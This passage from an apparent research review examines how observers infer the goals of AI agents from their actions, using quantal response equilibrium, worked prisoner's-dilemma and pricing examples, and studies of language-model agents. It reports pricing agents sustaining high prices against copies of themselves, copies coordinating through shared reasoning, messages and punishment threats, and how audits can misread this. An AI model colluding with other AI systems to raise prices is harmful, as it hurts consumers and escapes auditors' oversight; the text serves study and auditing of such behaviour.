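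Bichler and colleagues found that the prices language models set depended on how the models were deployed. Agents that set a price every period after seeing the raw prices from recent periods kept prices high when competing with copies of themselves. Agents that saw summaries and chose a distribution of prices every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. An observer who inferred rewards from prices alone could attribute different goals to the same model in the two deployments.

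### Copies of one model

QRE assumes that agents randomize independently given the state. Two copies of a model can satisfy this if each samples its own reply, but not if both respond to a detail the observer hasn't recorded. For example, copies that always pick the first option will make the same choice if their prompts list the options in the same order. This correlation distorts the inferred rewards in the same way as pooling data from two equilibria, and recording the order as part of the state solves the problem. Zhao and colleagues' data can't show how common such correlation is, because each model answered separately and without any shared signal.

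An agent's goals are harder to infer when it reasons that its copy will probably do whatever it does. The weights in the averaged reward then depend on the agent's own action, which the standard formula doesn't allow. Ferraz and colleagues describe work by Meulemans and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents cooperated with similar agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, apparently because they reasoned this way.

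For example, suppose both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that expects its copy to match its choice 90% of the time values cooperating at 2.7 and defecting at 1.4. At τ = 1, it cooperates 79% of the time. An observer who assumes the players choose independently calculates that cooperating earns the agent 1.8 less than defecting, and so infers an extra reward of 3.1 for cooperating. This looks like altruism, but with an unrelated partner who cooperated just as often, the agent would cooperate only 14% of the time.

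Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the pairs carefully. To rule out identical policies and joint pretraining as causes of high prices, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) replaces any pair of pricing agents that has either.

### Messages and threats

Messages can coordinate agents in a similar way. Suppose two robots in the corridor care only about the current step and use messages to take turns going. Each goes half the time, but they never go together. An observer who can't see the messages infers that going is worth the same as waiting on average. If the observer knows that going together earns −1, they then infer that going alone is worth 1, when its true value is 2.

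If the observer records the messages, each message becomes part of the state and the formula works again, although many messages may be too rare to be useful. Without the messages, the observer can at least tell from the joint frequencies that the robots are coordinating. The observer can also use the conditions for correlated equilibrium, which require that neither robot would gain by deviating alone from the joint plan. But these conditions are inequalities, so the observer learns less from them than from the log formula.

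Threats create a similar problem when they depend on history the observer ignores. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma above are two firms, and cooperating means charging a high price. If either firm charges a low price, a price war starts in the next period and then has a 20% chance of ending each period. The war doesn't change the profit from any pair of prices. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, there is a QRE in which each firm charges the high price 99.7% of the time in normal periods and 10% of the time during a war.

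An observer who doesn't distinguish price wars from normal periods sees each firm charge the high price 97% of the time. Treating each period as a separate game, the observer infers that the high price is worth 1.7 more than the low one, but it earns 2.0 less in that period. If a new rival always charged the high price, the observer would expect the firm to charge it 97% of the time, but the firm would undercut the rival 98% of the time. Adding the price war to the state fixes the model, but wars occupy only 3% of periods, so the observer would need a lot of data.

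Frick tested for threats by forcing one algorithm to undercut its rival for one period. After 50,000 periods of training, undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of tests because the rival had learned to punish it. In the other tests, the algorithm could have gained from undercutting, though usually by no more than 1%. Similar prices can therefore come from threats or from incomplete learning, even though every algorithm was trained to maximize profit. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that a policy of punishing any undercutting forever can be an equilibrium if firms value future profits enough.

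*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* suggests using inferred rewards to audit pricing algorithms. Its method assumes that one firm's gain is the other's loss, but two firms that keep prices high both benefit. An audit should also record past prices and test how the algorithms respond to undercutting.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's repeated prisoner's dilemma included messages, and the models cooperated 89–95% of the time. Yet the fitted λ was zero for every model with usable data, probably because the assumed payoffs usually favoured defection. With such payoffs, a logit model predicts cooperation at most half the time, and it reaches that maximum at λ = 0. The experiment doesn't show whether the messages or the repetition produced the cooperation.

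### Predicting behaviour and identifying goals

An observer doesn't need to know agents' rewards to predict how they will behave with their current partners in the same environment. If the agents have stopped learning, their past action frequencies are enough. In the bluffing game, a fixed rate for each model worked at least as well as QRE.

To predict how an agent will behave with new partners, an observer must know how its reward depends on the others' actions. Learning this may require changing the agent's partners or actively probing it. For AI agents, the observer must also know the reference policy, what the agents believe about the new partners, and whether they treat copies of themselves differently. Villin and Dimitrakakis tested such predictions only on simulated agents that satisfied their model's assumptions.

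An inferred goal should also stay the same when only the description of the situation changes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun gave two models three descriptions of the bluffing game. With a low-value hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under all three. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and 65–67% under the others. The log formula would raise GPT-4o-mini's inferred value of bluffing by about 3τ, although the payoffs were the same. The new descriptions also left out the word "bluff" and made the range of legal claims more prominent, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

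Even stable behaviour doesn't show what produces it. Ferraz and colleagues compared a version of Qwen2.5 before and after instruction training. Both versions made almost identical choices, and the researchers could detect the payoff advantage of each action in the internal activity of both. But after the researchers accounted for the payoffs themselves, this internal signal helped to predict choices only in the trained version. An observer using the log formula would assign both versions nearly the same reward and miss this difference.
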